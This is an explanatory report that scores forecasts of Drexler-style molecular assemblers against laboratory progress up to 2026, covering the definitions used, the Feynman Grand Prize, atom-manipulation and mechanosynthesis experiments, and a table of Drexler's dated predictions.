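# The track record of molecular assembler forecasts since Engines of Creation

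## What is a molecular assembler, and what would count as having one?

A molecular assembler is a proposed machine, far smaller than a living cell, that would build things by bringing reactive molecules together one at a time under the control of a program. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler sketched the idea in a scientific paper in 1981 and named the machine in a popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986). That same year, he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes the technology. Drexler, people around the institute, transhumanists (who hope to use technology to lift the limits of the human body and mind) and early writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence have since predicted when the assembler would arrive, and many of the predicted dates have passed.

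Scoring those forecasts requires a definition of a molecular assembler, but the definition changed over time. Drexler revised his design within two decades, and "nanotechnology", his word for the whole field, came to include materials made without assemblers.

### The machine of 1986

Drexler began with how clumsily existing tools handled atoms. Chipmakers in 1986 patterned silicon with light and chemical sprays, and each transistor still held trillions of atoms. Chemists did make specific molecules, but they mixed the ingredients in a liquid and let them collide. Drexler gave the example of a lumpy molecule with a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface. A chemist would have little hope of replacing one particular hydrogen, because the small molecules in the flask seldom react at just one spot on a large one.

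An assembler would hold the large molecule still and press the small one against the right place. This is called mechanosynthesis, which means making or breaking chosen chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting parts. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle explain in their technical survey of the field, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), why this should work better than stirring. A molecule held against its target reacts as if it were present at an extremely high concentration, which is also part of how enzymes work. The arm can also push, which can supply the energy for a reaction that would not otherwise run. Heat makes everything at this scale shake, but Drexler argued in 1981 that the shaking in typical structures covers only a modest fraction of the distance between atoms, so a tool could still reach the right one.

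In a description that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, the assembler would look like a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box would read instructions from a tape and turn them into mechanical signals that move the arm and change the tool at its tip. Conveyors would bring in some molecules to power the motors and others as building material, which would bond to the unfinished structure on contact. Drexler expected the assembler to work quickly, citing enzymes that process almost a million molecules a second.

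Cells already contain something similar to an assembler, the ribosome, which reads a strand of RNA and joins amino acids into a protein in the order specified by the strand. Drexler called ribosomes "primitive assemblers" and took them as proof that programmable molecular machines can work. But a ribosome can only add amino acids to the end of a chain, while an assembler would attach almost any reactive molecule known to chemists anywhere on the workpiece. Drexler expected engineers to build their first molecular machines from specially designed proteins, then use them to make a second generation from tougher materials. He called the second-generation machines assemblers, but not the first.

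With assemblers, Drexler wrote, people could build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", including more assemblers. As Freitas and Merkle point out, the phrase "universal assembler" occurs in *Engines of Creation* only as a section heading, and Drexler wrote in the same book that assemblers could not build everything that could exist. A machine could therefore fall well short of universality and still count as an assembler. Deciding how far short is the most subjective part of scoring the forecasts.

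### From assembler to nanofactory

Six years later Drexler published *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his doctoral thesis at MIT. It describes a factory that, according to Freitas and Merkle, would take in a solution of small organic molecules and make objects of about a kilogram, some 20 centimetres across, in about an hour. Ten stages of progressively larger machines would join small parts into bigger ones, a method called convergent assembly. The book also describes a robot arm that has about four million atoms without its base and measures 30 by 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Drexler calculated that the arm might misplace a molecule only once in 10<sup>15</sup> operations.

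He had not yet given up the free-floating assembler. The same book describes a minimal version with about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, floating in a liquid that supplies its raw materials. Freitas and Merkle report that it could tolerate one error in every 10<sup>8</sup> operations. At one operation per atom, that is roughly one error for every five copies it made of itself.

By 2004 the emphasis had shifted completely from tiny free-roaming copiers to nanofactories, desktop-sized systems of fixed molecular machinery that would make large products with atomic precision. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued for nanofactories in "Safe exponential manufacturing", whose abstract appears in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004). Free-roaming copiers now looked needlessly complicated and inefficient, and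 they had given rise to the fear of grey goo, in which runaway self-copying machines consume the living world. A machine taken out of a nanofactory, by contrast, would stop working. In its own history of the field, the Foresight Institute adds a motive that has little to do with engineering: the picture of swarming, nearly indestructible artificial microbes had kept many scientists from taking Drexler seriously.

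When Phoenix and Drexler wrote that self-replication "is unnecessary", they were dropping only the autonomous replicator, a small machine that copies itself without a factory around it. Making useful amounts of product would still require machines that build more machines. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> atoms, so a single arm that placed a million atoms a second would need some 1.6 billion years to assemble it. Doing the job in an hour would take about 14 trillion arms, and the only plausible way to get that many is to have arms build arms, which would take 44 doublings starting from one. J. Storrs Hall made the same point in *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems*: without self-replication, mechanosynthesis would yield only microscopic amounts of product. Phoenix himself had described a factory of many small fabricators that could duplicate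 itself as a whole, in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003).

### What happened to the word "nanotechnology"

In 1986 Drexler used "nanotechnology" and "molecular technology" as synonyms for handling individual atoms and molecules with control and precision. He classed even microchips with very small features as "bulk technology", because their makers moved atoms in large groups rather than individually. Merkle kept to this usage in an article for MIT Technology Review, *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*, which uses "nanotechnology" and "molecular manufacturing" interchangeably.

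Elsewhere, the word "nanotechnology" came to cover nearly anything with nanometre-sized parts. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, counts carbon nanotubes, DNA origami (strands of DNA that fold into designed shapes) and scanning tunnelling microscopes as nanotechnology in this broad sense. It doesn't count them as atomically precise manufacturing, the later name for what Drexler proposed, because none can be used to manufacture large structures under programmed control. Drexler complained about this difference in meaning in a letter for the twentieth anniversary of *Engines of Creation*. He wrote that governments seemed from a distance to be spending heavily on his vision, but that molecular manufacturing had been "a taboo subject for a decade" in the United States.

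Forecasts about "nanotechnology" are hard to score because the word can also refer to materials such as carbon nanotubes. Suppose a forecaster wrote in 1995 that nanotechnology would transform manufacturing by 2010. In 2010 he could point to a tennis racket stiffened with carbon nanotubes and claim he was right. But if he also predicted, in the same passage, machines that repair cells from inside or factories that copy themselves, then he was forecasting assemblers, whatever he called them, and the racket doesn't fulfill his forecast. Some forecasts are too vague to classify even this way, and should count as neither successes nor failures.

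### Four levels of success

Between a laboratory curiosity and a nanofactory lies a good deal of ground, and it helps to divide it up:

1. Someone moves single atoms, or makes or breaks single bonds, with a probe. The usual instrument is a scanning probe microscope, whose very sharp tip can image, and sometimes move, single atoms on a surface.
2. Someone builds a designed three-dimensional part by mechanosynthesis.
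3. Someone builds a programmable, general-purpose assembler.
4. Someone builds a system that copies itself, or a nanofactory with useful output.

A forecast of "assemblers" comes true at level 3. Forecasts of nanofactories, replicators or "nanowar" come true only at level 4. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the word "nanowar" around 1999 for large-scale military use of the technology. Levels 1 and 2 are progress, but everyone who promised an assembler by a certain year promised more than that.

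Level 3 is lenient towards the forecasters because it does not require an assembler to build more assemblers, as the one Drexler described in 1986 could. His own vocabulary gives this leniency some support. According to the Foresight Institute, he used a separate word, "replicators", for assemblers that could copy themselves. A single slow arm on a laboratory bench would qualify if it could build a wide range of structures from instructions.

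Some borderline cases do not count as molecular assemblers. Bacteria engineered to produce insulin build it with ribosomes, which make only proteins. A molecular machine that can switch between a few related products is programmable but not general-purpose. DNA origami can produce intricate shapes from a detailed plan, but no machine positions the strands, which drift until they stick in place.

### What kind of statement is it?

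Forecasts also differ in form, which determines what a missed date proves. The simplest form is a single date, such as "we will have assemblers in 2015", which is either right or wrong by a measurable number of years.

A forecast that gives a range of dates is harder to prove wrong than one that gives a single date. Drexler wrote in 1986 that these developments would sweep the world "within ten to fifty years", which means between 1996 and 2036. That forecast cannot fail until 2036 is over, and it gives little information about any particular decade. Still, quoting only the early end of the range and calling the forecast a miss would be wrong.

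A forecaster who gives assemblers a 50 per cent chance of existing by 2020 has not made a mistake if none exist by then. Only a set of such forecasts, or a single one close to 0 or 100 per cent, can show that the forecaster was badly calibrated.

A conditional forecast applies only if something else happens first, as in "ten years after a well-funded programme begins". If nobody funds the programme, the forecast remains untested. Pointing to the unmet condition is a fair defence if the forecaster stated it in the original forecast, but a poor one if they added it after the date had passed. Drexler's claim that the race towards the technology would continue has a broader condition, "Barring worldwide destruction or worldwide controls", but no date, so it cannot miss a deadline.

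"Conservative" planning dates are the easiest kind to misjudge. A conservative date is late for a promised benefit but early for a danger, because it is safer to prepare for a danger too soon than too late. A writer who says "to be safe, assume that assemblers could exist by 2010" is recommending a margin of safety and may expect them in 2030, so it is unfair to count 2010 as his prediction. Yet people do repeat such dates as predictions, and sometimes build arguments on them.

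Claims of feasibility are not forecasts. Drexler wrote in 1986 that assemblers "definitely are feasible", and he may be right however many predicted dates pass. The Foresight Institute makes the same distinction in its history, saying that one can be confident that important technologies will approach the limits of physical law, but not about how, when or at what cost.

### A test fixed in advance: the Feynman Grand Prize

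The Foresight Institute once set numerical criteria for what it would accept as a breakthrough. It offered the $250,000 Feynman Grand Prize to the first person or group to build two devices, a robot arm and a computing device. Freitas and Merkle date the offer to November 1995, while the institute's own history gives 1996. The prize was certainly open by June 1996, when the software developer Hal Finney discussed its rules in an online newsgroup post, *Feynman Grand Prize comments* (1996), and mentioned hopes of raising the sum to $1,000,000. Most of the money came from James Von Ehr, the founder of the nanotechnology company Zyvex, and the investor Marc Arnold.

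Freitas and Merkle summarise the conditions. The arm must fit inside a cube 100 nanometres on a side and move through any sequence of positions it is given within a 50-nanometre cube. It must be accurate to 0.1 nanometre, less than the width of an atom, and make at least 1,000 accurate movements a second for a full minute. The computing device must fit inside a 50-nanometre cube, correctly add any two 8-bit binary numbers, discarding overflow, and output the answer as a pattern of raised bumps on an atomically precise surface. A conventional design for such an adder needs 94 logic gates. Both devices may take their instructions as sound, light, electricity, diffusing chemicals or the motion of a single mechanical linkage. Neither has to copy itself, but the winner must give the judges at least 32 copies of each device to examine and destroy.

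The prize's formal requirements fall short of level 3, since the arm doesn't have to bond anything. Finney thought the gap was small in practice. He argued that a team able to build a working arm of that size would have to be able to build virtually any device of that size, and that a scale model of the Eiffel Tower would have been as useful a test. The only thing he found missing was mass production, since a laboratory might make 32 arms and have no way to make a billion. Winning the prize would therefore be strong evidence for level 3 but almost none for level 4.

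Finney also complained that the bumps excluded an all-electronic adder, however small and fast, and that the low number of copies suited researchers who worked with probe microscopes. If assemblers came out of biotechnology instead, he thought, the prize would be little more than a belated congratulation. Another member of the newsgroup defended the bumps, arguing that an assembler's computer has to drive machinery. The prize's advantage over most of the forecasts is that its conditions were public before anyone could know the result. It has no deadline, and the institute still lists it as unclaimed.

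## What had been built by the end of 2026?

As of early October 2026, nobody had built a molecular assembler, and nothing laboratories had made public could plausibly become one by December. Researchers could slide atoms across a surface and remove single atoms from it. In experiments that had not yet passed peer review, a Canadian company had also built small carbon structures by pressing molecules against silicon. That recent result makes it harder than it was a year earlier to judge whether anyone has reached level 2, a designed three-dimensional part.

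### Moving atoms one at a time

In November 1989 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer spelled out the name of their employer, IBM, with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp metal tip so close to a surface that electrons leak across the gap. The strength of this current shows the height of the surface under the tip. To move an atom, they lowered the tip until it attracted the xenon, dragged the atom along and lifted the tip away. The job reportedly took about 22 hours. They worked at 4 kelvin (–269 °C) because xenon clings so weakly to nickel that it would drift away if the surface were much warmer. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) treats this experiment as the beginning of the field. The experiment reached level 1, although Eigler and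 Schweizer made no chemical bonds.

In 1999, H. J. Lee and Wilson Ho used the tip of a probe to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule, carry it to an iron atom on a silver surface at 13 kelvin and bond the two. They then bonded a second carbon monoxide molecule to the same iron atom. They used voltage and current to pick up and release the molecules, so moving the tip was only part of the process.

In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues carried out mechanosynthesis in its simplest form, moving one atom at a time at a single site without electricity. They used an atomic force microscope, which measures the force on the tip instead of a current. At about 78 kelvin they pressed the tip gently onto a chosen silicon atom, pulled the atom out of the surface and later put one back into the gap. Five years later several members of the team used a related method at room temperature to write the letters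 "Si" in silicon atoms within a layer of tin.

The work has since become easier to automate. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (September 2026) described a microscope at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran under AI control for 25 hours. One program located molecules on a copper surface, and another learned by trial and error which current, voltage and speed would move them into place without damaging the microscope's tip. The system arranged 37 molecules in a honeycomb, and measurements showed that electrons in the pattern behaved as they do in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The study was published in the peer-reviewed journal *ACS Nano*.

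The headline "Atom by atom" overstates the Oak Ridge result, since the microscope moved whole molecules and did not join them together. It needed about 900 attempts of roughly a minute each, and a person still had to repair the tip occasionally. Eigler and Schweizer had placed almost the same number of atoms in about the same time 37 years earlier. The method isn't limited to that pace, since a group at Delft arranged missing chlorine atoms into a memory of about 8,000 bits in 2016, but the Oak Ridge system mainly saves labour and belongs at level 1.

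### Removing hydrogen from silicon

Zyvex Labs in Texas works on a faster technique, hydrogen depassivation lithography. It starts with a silicon surface on which a hydrogen atom caps every reactive spot. A microscope tip sends current into a chosen silicon–hydrogen bond and breaks it. As *Model-based Control of the Scanning Tunneling Microscope* (2023) explains, the exposed silicon is highly reactive and soon bonds with other atoms or molecules. Engineers can therefore draw a pattern of bare spots and let in a gas to place phosphorus atoms, for instance, very near where they want them. Researchers have used this technique to make transistors that work through a single atom.

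The tip can draw fine lines slowly or coarse lines quickly. *Constant di/dz Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2024) reports that below 4.5 volts it produces lines 0.768 nanometres wide with atomically sharp edges. Above 7 volts, the lines are 4 to 5 nanometres wide with rough edges. The section on Zyvex's work in Schofield, Fisher and colleagues' *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) gives speeds of about 100 atoms a second in the fine mode and about 1,000 in the coarse mode, and says large-scale production would need an improvement of several orders of magnitude. In January 2025, Zyvex had a precise tool for patterning silicon and was trying to speed it up.

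The technique counts as level 1, since the tip breaks single bonds at chosen places. It does not reach level 2, because the tip only removes atoms, and it does so with electric current. The material added afterwards comes from a gas whose molecules hit the surface in random orientations. Barrera and colleagues note that engineers have achieved atomically precise placement with only a few substances, including phosphorus and arsenic. Still, the technique has the clearest practical use of all the methods here.

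### Programmable molecules and DNA arms

Chemists have taken a different approach, making machines that are themselves molecules. David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester published the best-known example in *Nature* in 2017. Their molecule holds a smaller one on an arm and can swing it between two sites, each of which steers a reaction differently. The chemists added chemicals in a chosen order to set the arm's position at each of two steps, which let them select one of four products. All four contain the same atoms joined in the same order and differ only in how those atoms are arranged in space.

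This is a real molecular machine that follows a program. Vast numbers of copies work at once in the same flask, so it avoids the slowness of a single microscope tip. But the chemists had to design the machine around one product, and making four variants of that product does not meet level 3.

DNA machines reach farther but are less precise. In 2010 Nadrian Seeman's group at New York University built a DNA "walker" that moved past three loading stations. Each station could deliver a gold particle or not, which gave eight possible products. In 2018 Friedrich Simmel's group in Munich described a DNA arm about 25 nanometres long on a plate 55 nanometres wide. Electric fields swung the arm to a new position within milliseconds, and the group used it to carry molecules and small particles.

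A computer-controlled arm of that size looks rather like the assembler described in 1986, but the DNA arm docks by pairing with another DNA strand. It is also floppy and accurate only to within nanometres, so it could not pick out a single atom of a workpiece. Neither the walker nor the arm performs mechanosynthesis, so neither reaches level 2 or 3.

### Carbon placed by mechanical force

CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that wants to sell atomically precise three-dimensional manufacturing, has come closest to level 2. The Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government fund it. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who wrote the 2004 survey of self-replicating machines, are co-authors on its papers.

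Reactions at an ordinary metal tip are hard to repeat because nobody knows exactly how the atoms at its end are arranged. CBN Nano began with this old problem. Its "inverted-mode" microscope swaps the roles of tip and surface. The moving part carries the workpiece, a silicon chip with a flat, clean terrace of known atomic structure, tens of nanometres across. The researchers scatter tall molecules they designed on the silicon surface opposite, and each molecule acts as a tip and produces an image of the chip.

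The standard molecule is a rigid cage of carbon with one germanium atom in it. Three legs fix it to the surface, and at the top sits a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. To place the carbon, the researchers go through these steps:

1. They find a molecule that stands upright and choose a target on the chip.
2. They raise the voltage until the iodine comes off, which leaves the carbon pair ready to react.
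3. They line the molecule up with the target and set the voltage to zero.
4. They bring the chip and the molecule together and pull them apart again, going 50 picometres (0.05 nanometres) deeper each time, until a bond forms and the carbon stays behind on the chip.
5. They move the chip over a fresh molecule, which images the result and can supply the next pair.

Electricity still prepares the reaction, but mechanical movement alone carries it out. The researchers can also use the same equipment to pull atoms off the chip. In their first result, from December 2025, Barrera and colleagues removed a single chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials at 4.4 kelvin.

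In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they had placed carbon pairs on silicon after removing hydrogen from the target sites. They arranged nine pairs (18 atoms) in an X. They also made a four-atom carbon chain by adding a second pair to one already in place, then built two such chains side by side. The structures stayed intact for days or longer at 4 kelvin.

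Cowie and colleagues published their failures along with their successes. The four transfers that produce the two chains succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of the time, with between 32 and 197 attempts at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing both chains, eight atoms in all, without a mistake is about 70 per cent.

Results were worse on bare silicon, without prepared sites. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) got the same molecule to leave its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others it tore a silicon atom off the chip. They could keep to a planned arrangement for only about five operations in a row. They then redesigned the molecule to favour removing silicon, with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the germanium. The new version removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at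 77 kelvin, which cheap liquid nitrogen can provide. They used it to dig an L-shaped pit about ten atoms in size.

These numbers come from the company. Blue and colleagues all work or have worked there, and the company has filed patents and keeps the underlying data as intellectual property, though academics may ask for some of it. In June 2026, *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM* (Thanabalasingam, 2026) described the December paper as "recently published work", but its reference entry lists the paper as "submitted for peer review". An abstract for the EIPBN nanofabrication conference gives the same status for that paper and an earlier one on the molecules. The abstract also claims "first demonstrations" of interactions "not achievable by any other known method". Oyabu's 2003 work with a silicon atom makes the broad version of that claim doubtful. The newer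 and better-supported achievement is joining carbon to carbon, step by step, at a chosen site.

The company also holds a 2023 patent on mechanosynthesis, with Merkle and Freitas among the inventors. A patent isn't evidence that the method works, so it adds nothing to the score.

The structures are also somewhat uncertain. The microscope shows bright and dark patches, which the researchers identify by comparing them with simulated images and ruling out alternatives. For the four-carbon chain, the simulated image matches the real one well but contains a detail that the real one lacks, which Cowie and colleagues attribute to limited resolution. The results are credible early reports that other laboratories should now try to repeat.

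Cowie and colleagues seem to have shown the operations needed for level 2 but not yet to have built the part. The case for level 2 is that they chose a structure in advance and built it by mechanosynthesis, and that the second carbon pair extends the first instead of lying beside it. But the largest pattern is a set of separate pairs on a flat surface, and each of the four-carbon chains is fixed to the silicon at both ends, so nobody could lift one off and use it as a part. The researchers themselves describe three-dimensional carbon architectures as something the work opens the way to.

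The gap to level 3 is much wider. *Mechanosynthesis*, Biostasis' commentary on these papers, lists what molecular manufacturing would need beyond a reliable reaction: many different reactions, specialised tools, error correction, automation and the integration of all these into one system. CBN Nano has published a handful of reactions and two main tools. Its error correction so far consists of picking up stray silicon atoms, which Blue and colleagues call "preliminary". Damian Allis, one of the company's chemists, had worked on the theory for over 22 years before he could announce experimental results (Future Timeline, 2026).

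### How long would a million atoms take?

A cube of diamond 18 nanometres on a side contains about a million atoms. That is a small part, a quarter the size of the robot arm in *Nanosystems*. Suppose a probe could place its atoms at 100 a second, the speed at which Zyvex's tip removes hydrogen with atomic precision:

1,000,000 atoms ÷ 100 atoms per second = 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 47 minutes.

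No one can place atoms fast enough to build one tiny part in an afternoon, a pace that would be tolerable in a laboratory. Zyvex's tip repeats one simple operation along a line, while CBN Nano's microscope has to find a fresh molecule, line it up and take new images for every transfer. The Oak Ridge system averaged about 40 minutes for each molecule it successfully placed. At that rate, placing a million would take 77 years, compared with about a second for an arm as fast as the enzymes Drexler cited in 1986.

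Errors are a bigger obstacle than speed. Across the four steps that Cowie and colleagues counted, 24 of 351 attempts failed, or about one in 15. Delivering a million carbon atoms in pairs would take 500,000 transfers, and about 34,000 of those would fail at that rate. Removing silicon succeeded in all 163 attempts, but that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2 per cent. The minimal assembler that Drexler proposed in 1992 could tolerate only one error in 100 million operations.

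### Headlines and the Grand Prize

The Nanofabricator Pro, from the Danish company Atlant 3D, doesn't reach even level 1, although some recent headlines suggest a more generous verdict. The machine deposits materials in extremely thin layers for chip and quantum research, and it can make samples of materials proposed by an AI model. Its control over layer thickness is useful, but it doesn't control where each atom goes. *Будущее уже наступило?* ("Has the future already arrived?") (Dexter, 2026) nonetheless introduced it to Russian readers as a "nanofabricator" with which AI can assemble matter one atom at a time.

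Proteins designed with AI are not general-purpose assemblers either, and ribosomes make them. They are, however, the nearest thing to the first-generation machines that Drexler had in mind in 1986, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins. Press coverage of the CBN Nano results was more restrained. Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) called them another step closer but "not quite yet the leap" to molecular assemblers.

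The Feynman Grand Prize remains unclaimed. It is separate from the annual Feynman Prizes, which the Foresight Institute gives for theory and experiment and which Baker won in 2004. Existing devices each meet only some of the Grand Prize's conditions. CBN Nano's microscope can position a molecule to within 0.1 nanometres, the precision required of the robot arm, but its silicon chip alone is 3 millimetres wide, and the whole arm has to fit inside a 100-nanometre cube. The Munich DNA arm is small enough but far too inaccurate. A winner would also have to build the 8-bit adder.

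### The verdict on each level

- **Level 1 (single atoms and bonds): reached.** Eigler and Schweizer moved atoms in 1989, Lee and Ho made a bond in 1999, and Oyabu and colleagues did the work by force alone in 2003.
- **Level 2 (a designed part): not reached, but close enough to dispute.** The case for it rests on a few carbon atoms and on papers that have not been through peer review.
- **Level 3 (an assembler): not reached.** No existing device builds a wide range of structures from instructions, even slowly and at 4 kelvin.
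- **Level 4 (a self-copying system or a nanofactory): not reached.** No one has built a working prototype of either.

The doubt about level 2 cannot rescue any forecast of an assembler. Each one whose date has passed counts as a miss.

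## What did Drexler and the groups around him predict?

Drexler disliked naming dates, and most of those he gave came with a range, a condition or a disclaimer. Later retellings often drop these qualifications. Some of the people around him were bolder, most of all those at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a small advocacy group where Chris Phoenix was director of research. CRN thought molecular manufacturing would "almost certainly" exist by 2020.

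### Ten to fifty years

The range of ten to fifty years comes from the first chapter of *Engines of Creation*. Drexler was answering readers who might ask why they shouldn't wait to see whether anyone could build an assembler. He replied that the technology would arrive within the expected lifetimes of "ourselves or our families", and that waiting could lead to many millions of deaths. The range was for when these developments would "sweep the world", presumably some time after the first assembler worked. He gave no calculation for either end of it.

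The chapter gives reasons to expect steady progress. Drexler thought that each step towards assemblers would put the next one within reach and bring immediate rewards, and that better computer-aided design would speed up the work. He saw designing new proteins as the first big step, and quoted William Rastetter of the biotechnology company Genentech, who suspected that designing enzymes from scratch would take less than ten or fifteen years.

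Drexler gave a range of ten to fifty years and no best guess, and nothing in the passage makes the middle of the range likelier than the ends. Some later readers remember the book as predicting assemblers in 30 years, or 2016. Thirty is a natural shorthand because it is the midpoint, but the paraphrase in MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999), "in a few decades", is closer to what he wrote.

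Five years later Drexler, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit published another popular book, *Unbounding the Future* (1991). In one chapter they imagined several ways nanotechnology might emerge in "perhaps, the next ten to twenty years", or between 2001 and 2011. In one story an isolated and defensive Japan builds the first molecular manipulator and sets off an arms race. They warned that such scenarios "don't represent predictions", and in another chapter they called the timetable unpredictable because it would depend on what people did with their time and resources. The scenarios therefore can't count as a missed forecast, but they do show which years seemed reasonable to Drexler as a setting. Those years lie in the first half of his 1986 range.

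### Fifteen years, twice in 1992

Drexler became more specific in 1992. When Eisenhart (1992), in *Nanotechnology*, asked him whether advanced molecular manufacturing was two, five or twenty years away, he said it was much easier to calculate how a molecule would behave than to estimate what a world full of researchers would do, but he still went through the steps.

Several laboratory researchers had told Drexler that the first step, a crude molecular manipulator, would take a few months. It would be an atomic force microscope with a protein fragment attached to its tip to hold a chosen molecule and put it in place. Turning that into a capable tool, and learning to build with it, might take five years. Drexler thought it "plausible" that researchers could then make machines with about a hundred moving parts. Each machine would be about 100 nanometres across and could do molecular construction,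 including building more machines of the same kind. A "multi-year" effort to make visible quantities of increasingly complex products would follow. Another five years of work, by then heavily funded, could lead to machinery able to build a very wide range of materials and structures.

Drexler added this up to fifteen years, but immediately said he "wouldn't place any great confidence on that number". Fifteen years from the interview is 2007. The total leaves about five years for the step he had called only "multi-year".

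The total depended on fast, cheap experiments. Drexler expected that a researcher could try something, find out what was wrong and try again in about a day, using equipment that cost no more than a high-end workstation. He could also point to a recent success, since Bill DeGrado at DuPont had designed a protein from scratch in 1988, two years after *Engines of Creation*. But Drexler complained that the chemists and biologists designing proteins mostly wanted to imitate nature, and made little or no effort to produce building blocks for larger systems.

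One intermediate step in the interview is a machine with a hundred moving parts that builds others like itself, which is close to the minimal assembler in *Nanosystems*. Drexler put it about five years away, around 1997. If it could make a wide range of structures, it would reach level 3, and its ability to copy itself would put it at level 4. Drexler said only that this might happen, but it is the earliest date for an assembler that his statements imply. He reached it by adding up the times for laboratory tasks.

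Drexler gave the same total to the US Senate that year. According to the science writer Ed Regis in *It's a small, small world*, he testified on 26 June 1992 before a subcommittee chaired by Al Gore. Gore understood him to mean that the basic research breakthroughs had already happened and only the applied research remained.

Gore then asked what advances Drexler would expect by 2010 if the field had the kind of federal and private support that biotechnology had received for ten years. Drexler said that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave, but not how fast a research programme would progress. He said his usual answer was that "fifteen years would not be surprising for major, large-scale applications".

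Fifteen years from 1992 is again 2007, for applications that would need level 4 and not just a first assembler. Gore's question assumed generous funding, although Drexler presented fifteen years as his usual reply, not as an estimate for Gore's condition. "Would not be surprising" is also weaker than "I expect", since someone can consider an event unsurprising in 2007 and still think it more likely in 2015. Even so, two separate records from 1992 show that fifteen years was his standard answer that year.

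### The planning dates of 1994

Drexler's most quoted statement about timing survives only in a summary of a talk he gave to more than 70 of the Foresight Institute's senior associates on 21 October 1994. Another speaker from that day posted the summary to an online newsgroup a month later. *10/21/94 Foresight Gathering* (Vetter, 1994) reports that Drexler gave two "conservative" estimates. Anyone who wanted to rely on nanotechnology should plan on twenty years, and anyone worried that competitors would get it first should plan on ten.

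Steven Vetter's report is probably right in substance. He knew the subject, having just helped to found a company that invested in molecular manufacturing, and two numbers with a reason for each are hard to misreport. The wording is less certain, because Vetter worked partly from another participant's notes and apologised in advance for any misrepresentations. The only word he put in quotation marks was "conservative"; he paraphrased the rest. The Foresight Institute repeated the advice in 2018 in nearly the same words, so its version probably comes from Vetter's post and doesn't confirm it independently.

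Online discussion later turned the advice into a claim that Drexler had put advanced nanotechnology "ten to twenty years away". This merged two safety margins, an early one for dangers and a late one for benefits, into a single estimate. If Drexler did mean them as margins, his own best guess lay somewhere between 2004 and 2014. The twenty-year figure still failed. The advice was supposed to keep people from relying on assemblers too early, but anyone who relied on having them in 2014 would have been badly let down.

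Vetter also recorded a less guarded remark, in which Drexler asked anyone who thought nanotechnology was a century away what researchers would be doing between 2035 and 2045 that was so difficult it would leave "more decades of work." He evidently found it hard to imagine the job lasting beyond the 2030s, which matches the far end of his 1986 range.

He then asked who in the room had children under five, and said those children would probably go through puberty and the singularity at the same time. He used "singularity" to mean the point when technical change, after accelerating for billions of years, becomes extremely abrupt. A child under five in 1994 would have turned 12 between about 2002 and 2006. The remark sounds like a joke and is weak evidence, but it fits the ten-year figure better than the twenty-year one.

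Some in the audience recalled that researchers in artificial intelligence and nuclear fusion had made similar-sounding promises. Drexler answered that those fields faced unanswered scientific questions, such as what intelligence is, while nanotechnology faced only engineering. Gore had heard much the same in 1992. The confidence behind all these dates depends on this distinction. If only engineering remained, someone could list the steps and estimate each one, as Drexler had done for Eisenhart. Any unnoticed scientific problems would be missing from that list, making the total too low.

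### Did his date stay still?

In 1995 *Wired* magazine asked a panel of people in the field when the first molecular assembler would arrive, and Drexler answered 2015. This is his clearest known forecast, since it names an event and a single year. It was wrong, as no assembler had been built by the end of 2015. Around 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky attributed a date of 2013 to Drexler, but that report is second-hand and may have left out conditions Drexler attached to the date.

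| Made in | What Drexler said | Year implied | Type of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | ten to fifty years | 1996–2036 | range |
| 1991 | "perhaps" ten to twenty years | 2001–2011 | setting for scenarios, with two co-authors |
| 1992 | fifteen years (interview) | 2007 | sum of steps, with low confidence |
| 1992 | fifteen years (Senate) | 2007 | "would not be surprising" |
| 1994 | plan on twenty years, or ten | 2014, or 2004 | planning dates, paraphrased |
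| 1995 | 2015 | 2015 | single date |
| about 1999 | 2013 | 2013 | attributed by Yudkowsky |

The evidence shows a forecast date that stayed near 2015 only for the second half of the 1990s. It rests on three figures from about five years, 2014, 2015 and 2013, one of them paraphrased and another second-hand. A longer series, in which the time remaining shrank from 30 years to 14, would have to start with the 2016 date, which is the later readers' midpoint. Both statements from 1992 also fall outside that pattern, since they point to 2007.

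The jump from 2007 to 2014 or 2015 may not have been a change of mind either. Someone who expected assemblers around 2010 could have given both dates, because a date that "would not be surprising" should come before the forecaster's best guess, and a conservative date for the benefits should come after it. But the *Wired* date looks like a best guess, and it is later than both 1992 figures, so the forecast probably slipped somewhat.

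Drexler's later statements were as confident as ever but did not name a year. MIT Technology Review reported that at the Foresight Institute's conference in November 1998, he insisted there was "no controversy" over who was right about nanotechnology. In 2009 a science writer asked him and three other pioneers how close the technology was. He answered that "progress is accelerating", according to *Real Nanotechnology Getting Closer, Says Drexler*, a Slashdot post by destinyland.

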